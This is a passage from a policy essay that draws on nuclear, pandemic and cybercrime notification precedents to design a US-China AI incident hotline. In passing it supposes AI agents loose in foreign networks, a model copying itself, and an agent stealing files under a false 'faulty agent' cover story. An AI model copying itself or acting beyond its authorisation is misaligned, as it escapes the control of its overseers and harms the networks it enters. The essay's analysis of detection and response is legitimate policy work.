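The best of these exchanges concerned the USS Liberty, an American intelligence ship that Israeli forces attacked on 8 June. Johnson immediately told Kosygin about the attack and explained that American aircraft flying towards the ship were only going to investigate. Kosygin, who hadn't known about the attack, passed the news to Egypt and told Johnson he had done so. This is the closest precedent for a call about an AI agent in foreign ports, because the sender explained an alarming movement before the other side could misread it. But the message was easy to send, since the Americans were the victims and had no wrongdoing to admit.

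Messages also worked better when the receiver could check them. Soviet newspapers had accused American planes of joining the Israeli attack. Johnson told Kosygin to look for himself, since "you know where our carriers are". Moscow asked its ships' crews in the Mediterranean, who had seen no American planes taking part, and the Soviet press stopped repeating the accusation. But Kosygin never told Johnson the result, so American diplomats kept rebutting a charge Moscow had dropped.

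The line was also much faster than the officials using it. The Soviet leadership apparently settled the text of one message by 3 am on 6 June but didn't send it until 1:34 pm. Johnson's reply reached Moscow at 6:43 that evening, 43 minutes after the two countries' UN ambassadors had started meeting. Simon and Simon conclude that a hotline is a poor way to negotiate, and that it loses much of its value when ordinary diplomats can't keep up with it.

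### Chernobyl and the duty to warn

Reactor four at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on Saturday 26 April 1986. The first warning in Sweden came at 9 am on Monday, when monitors at the Forsmark nuclear plant showed high radiation. The staff assumed one of their own reactors was leaking. They searched the plant and tested some 600 workers before they looked abroad, according to Time.

The Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986) records that Sweden's radiation authority heard about the radiation at about 10 am and had a task force meeting half an hour later. The wind direction suggested that the radiation came from the Soviet Union. Sweden's embassy in Moscow asked Soviet officials whether there had been an accident, and they denied it. The embassy asked again that afternoon and got the same answer, according to the Kyiv Post. At 9 pm, nearly three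 days after the explosion, a newsreader on Moscow television read out four sentences admitting that an accident had damaged a reactor.

Five months later, governments adopted the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986). It requires a country to notify "forthwith" any state that an accident may affect, directly or through the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency. The duty begins as soon as a dangerous release across a border is likely. The government then sends whatever information it has, including an "assumed" cause if it hasn't established the actual one, and adds to it later. Every country must also keep a contact point available at all hours.

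Most of this would suit an AI treaty with little rewording. The text's drafters solved the problem of wanting to finish investigating before warning others, which delayed OpenAI's warning to Australia.

The treaty's weakness is that the country that has the accident judges whether the release could affect another country's safety. Countries can also opt out of binding arbitration, and they don't have to warn others about accidents outside the treaty's list, which doesn't include nuclear weapons.

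The arrangement faced a test in the autumn of 2017, when monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive by-product of nuclear fission. When the IAEA asked its members about it, 36 countries sent in measurements. All of them, and nine others without monitoring equipment, denied having had an accident, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Atmospheric models pointed to the southern Urals in Russia, where the Mayak reprocessing plant is. *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release* describes the release as probably the largest accidental one ever from civilian reprocessing, and says no country had taken responsibility for it. Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, has always maintained that none of its plants had an incident, World Nuclear News reports.

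The radiation in Europe was far too weak to require protective measures, so even if the cloud was Russian, Moscow could argue that it had owed nobody a warning. The treaty didn't produce an admission, but Europe's detectors gave its governments most of the information they needed.

### What the WHO heard from Wuhan

Under the World Health Organization's 2005 rules, a government has 48 hours to assess an urgent health event. If the event might be an international emergency, the government must tell the WHO within another 24 hours. An event that could spread qualifies if it is also serious or unexpected, so officials don't need to know its cause before they report it.

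*COVID-19* (2021), by the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, describes three routes by which the WHO learned of an unexplained pneumonia in the Chinese city of Wuhan on 31 December 2019. None was a formal report from the Chinese government. Taiwan's disease control agency emailed the WHO after seeing press reports, a disease-monitoring website posted a machine translation of a Chinese business story, and the WHO's office in China noticed a public bulletin from Wuhan's health commission. The WHO asked for more information on 1 January, Chinese officials briefed it on the 3rd, and it alerted every government on the 5th.

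Chinese officials answered within days, which was slower than the rules intended. But unlike news of Chernobyl, news of the outbreak was public almost at once.

The disputes are mostly about how quickly China shared the details that followed. A Chinese laboratory had sequenced almost the whole genome by 2 January, but the sequence became public only on the 11th. An Associated Press investigation carried by CBS News reported that officials released it after one laboratory had published without waiting for them, then took at least two more weeks to give the WHO detailed patient data. The investigation largely blamed strict controls on information and competition inside China's health system. *The impact of Public Health Emergency (PHE) on the news dissemination strength* summarises Beijing's own white paper, which emphasises that the national health commission shared the sequence with the WHO.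 Both accounts can be true, since officials could have shared the sequence after a delay.

Foreign governments also made poor use of the warning they got. On 30 January the WHO declared an international emergency, its highest level of alert, with 98 known cases in 18 countries outside China. Most governments did little until March. The panel calls February "a lost month" and thinks that waiting seemed less burdensome than acting while the danger was uncertain. It also faults the WHO for advising governments only on the available evidence, when it could have told them to assume that the virus spread between people until evidence showed otherwise.

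An AI warning could fail in the same way. If the US government reports that a model *may* be copying itself and a foreign ministry asks for proof, the ministry will lose the hours in which cutting a few connections would help.

### Police who ask for less

The Budapest Convention, a 2001 cybercrime treaty, sets up a contact network with a more modest purpose. Each member country must have a contact point, with trained and equipped staff, that other members' police can reach day and night. A typical urgent request is to stop a company from deleting data. The company then keeps the records for at least 60 days while the foreign police make a formal request to see them. A 2014 review by the treaty's own committee found that replies to such formal requests normally took six months to two years.

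The network separates the small, urgent step of preserving a log from the larger step that countries contest. A country can preserve a log without revealing anything to the other country or admitting fault, so this step is easy to agree to at night.

In the earlier example of an attack on a company in Tokyo, Japanese police could use this network to ask the United States to preserve AI companies' logs, since both countries are members. China and Russia are not members. The treaty is also meant for criminal investigations, and an intrusion that nobody intended may not be a crime.

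### The call China declined in February 2023

On 4 February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had drifted across the United States. Washington called it a spy balloon, while Beijing said it was a weather balloon that had strayed. The US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, immediately requested a secure call with his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. China declined, according to Philstar's *China refused call with Pentagon chief on day of balloon downing* (2023). The Washington Times (2023) reported that China's defence ministry said the Americans had failed to create "a proper atmosphere" for talking.

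A call would have been more useful some days earlier, while the balloon was crossing the United States. RSIS's *A Crisis in Communication* reports that senior American diplomats asked Beijing about it and at first got no answer, then got information slowly. Officials now want an AI line for almost exactly this situation, in which one government's device is loose in another's territory and the two disagree about whether it is there by accident.

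The military hotline between the United States and China is slow by design. Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023) explains that under a 2008 agreement, one capital requests a call and the other has 48 hours to respond. David Sedney, the American official who negotiated the agreement, said that Chinese staff answered test calls and thanked the Americans for holiday greetings. When the subject was sensitive, they promised to check with their leaders, but nothing happened. In March 2009, when Chinese vessels surrounded an American surveillance ship, nobody answered the hotline, and officials didn't speak until about 24 hours later.

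A successful test call doesn't show that the person who answers will have permission to talk in a crisis. China's system relies on slow deliberation among political leaders, which leaves little room for two generals to settle something between themselves. The Soviet leadership had the same problem in 1967.

Suspicion is another reason. Chinese leaders see a hotline partly as a way for Americans to talk their way out of the consequences of a provocation, according to Fortune. Michael Green, a former White House adviser on Asia, told The Christian Science Monitor in *US-China conundrum* that Beijing avoids steps that might make provocative behaviour seem normal. The worry has some merit, because a navy may risk more close encounters if a phone call makes them less dangerous. Similarly, a government may be more relaxed about a reckless test by one of its companies if it can always ring up and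 apologise.

Beijing also uses the channels to bargain. It suspended several military talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. It agreed to restore them in November 2023. Huang, Kardon and Sheehan (2023), in *Three Takeaways From the Biden-Xi Meeting*, describe this as a long-standing pattern in which China withholds contact to show displeasure and then offers to resume it as a concession.

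### Geneva and Lima

At the same meeting in November 2023, the two governments agreed to hold official talks on AI, which took place in Geneva in May 2024. According to Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while China sent foreign-policy officials who wanted relief from export controls. Singer counts the talks as a failure, and there was no second round. Xiao (2026), writing from Tsinghua University in Beijing, finds it remarkable in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that the two leading AI powers then went more than two years without an official dialogue.

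In November 2024, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a small result, partly because few people would disagree with it. But Chinese officials often suspect that American proposals for reducing risk are attempts to hold China back, so even an obvious statement took work to agree on. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, has since argued that nothing can replace direct talks between governments, "even if it is quite modest at first". The statement didn't set up a hotline or require either government to report anything.

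Within weeks of the Geneva talks, Ruhl (2024) proposed a hotline in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*. By 2026, China's view of its own exposure had changed. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute says that Beijing first treated Anthropic's Mythos model as hype or a pretext for restrictions, then began to worry that American companies could build powerful hacking tools, deny them to China and leave Chinese networks exposed. That worry gives Beijing its own reason to want warnings, which it seems to have lacked in Geneva.

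### Why a government would call

These cases suggest a simple way to think about when a government will admit an accident. Suppose an admission costs it A in embarrassment and compensation. If it says nothing, others find out anyway with probability q, and it then pays A plus a further penalty B for having hidden the accident. Silence costs q × (A + B) on average, so speaking up is cheaper when

q > A / (A + B)

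With invented values of 6 for A and 4 for B, the government should speak up if the chance of discovery is above 60 percent. A treaty that makes silence a breach might raise B to 9, which would lower the threshold to 40 percent. If the government also doesn't have to accept blame in its first message, A might fall to 3, which would lower the threshold to 25 percent. This calculation leaves out the main benefit of a warning between nuclear powers, which is that the other side doesn't retaliate by mistake.

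Outside detection raises q directly, and it did more to reveal the truth about Chernobyl than any promise did. AI incidents are harder to trace than fallout. Hugging Face could tell that an AI agent had attacked it but not whose agent it was, and Australia noticed nothing. Better methods for tracing agents, which GovAI recommends for other reasons, would therefore make governments more willing to use an alert channel.

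A narrow subject helps because officials can answer without settling anything else, as with the police requests to preserve data. Technical staff at both ends can judge a message without waiting for a minister. The right staff may be hard to find in China. Huang and colleagues noted in 2023 that the internet regulator wrote the country's AI rules while the science ministry led its delegation to Britain's AI summit.

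In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren come closest to designing a channel based on these lessons. The table compares their plan with the US-China line agreed in September 2026 and Singapore's reporting pilot.

| Condition | US-China line | Singapore's pilot | Godek and Elmgren |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow subject | Serious incidents, with no public definition | Participants would agree on categories first | Narrow scope and shared definitions |
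| Routine use | No tests announced | A trial of the reporting process | Regular meetings |
| Technical staff | No office named | Experts from interested countries | Technical officials, industry and cybersecurity staff |
| Outside detection | None announced | Reports from businesses and others who use AI | Routine sharing of information on incidents |
| Duty before fault is known | A promise to alert promptly, with no public rule on uncertain cases | None, since reporting is voluntary | Notification procedures, not yet written |

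The last row is the weakest for all of them. Bessent's phrase "its models" works only if somebody has already traced the incident. The 1986 wording would be better because a government would report as soon as it thought a system on its territory was likely to cause harm abroad, and could correct the reported cause later.

Godek and Elmgren take the US-China military maritime talks as their model, because those talks have shown that the two governments can keep up a dialogue if it is regular, narrow and useful to both. But China suspended the maritime talks, among others, in 2022, so regular meetings evidently don't protect a channel from an unrelated dispute.

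### Lies and delays

The hotline's first serious message may have been a deception. Kosygin's text of 5 June 1967 called for an end to the fighting but proposed no steps, and it could have waited a few hours. It mentioned only Israel and Egypt, although Syria and Jordan had been fighting for hours. Kosygin had also inspected the equipment before the war and said that he might need it soon. Simon and Simon think that Moscow wrote the message in advance, perhaps to gain time for Arab armies that it expected to win, but they admit that the Soviet leaders may have been badly informed. Five days later, Kosygin used the hotline to threaten military action.

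An attacking government could do something similar with AI. Its officials would call to say that a faulty agent was loose and that engineers needed until morning to fix it. Meanwhile, the agent would keep stealing files.

A call does little harm if the receiver doesn't relax its own efforts because of it. Johnson answered Kosygin within about an hour, but his diplomats kept working for a ceasefire at the United Nations. Sweden kept measuring radiation while Moscow issued denials. Port staff could follow the same rule by adding precautions in response to a message from abroad, but removing them only after checking the message themselves. They would keep blocking the agent's addresses until they had checked the Americans' explanation.

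Under that rule, a rival could still send false alarms to get ports to disconnect themselves. This is another reason to let weak evidence trigger only small, reversible steps.

The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* accepts crisis channels because they don't constrain American companies, but warns against letting the talks drift towards enforceable limits that rivals could exploit. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) wanted the September dialogue to cover enforceable limits. Both are reasonable aims, but they are a good argument for running the alert line separately from talks on limits. If the same officials handle incidents and limits on development, a dispute over limits could close the line, as the dispute over Taiwan closed the military talks.
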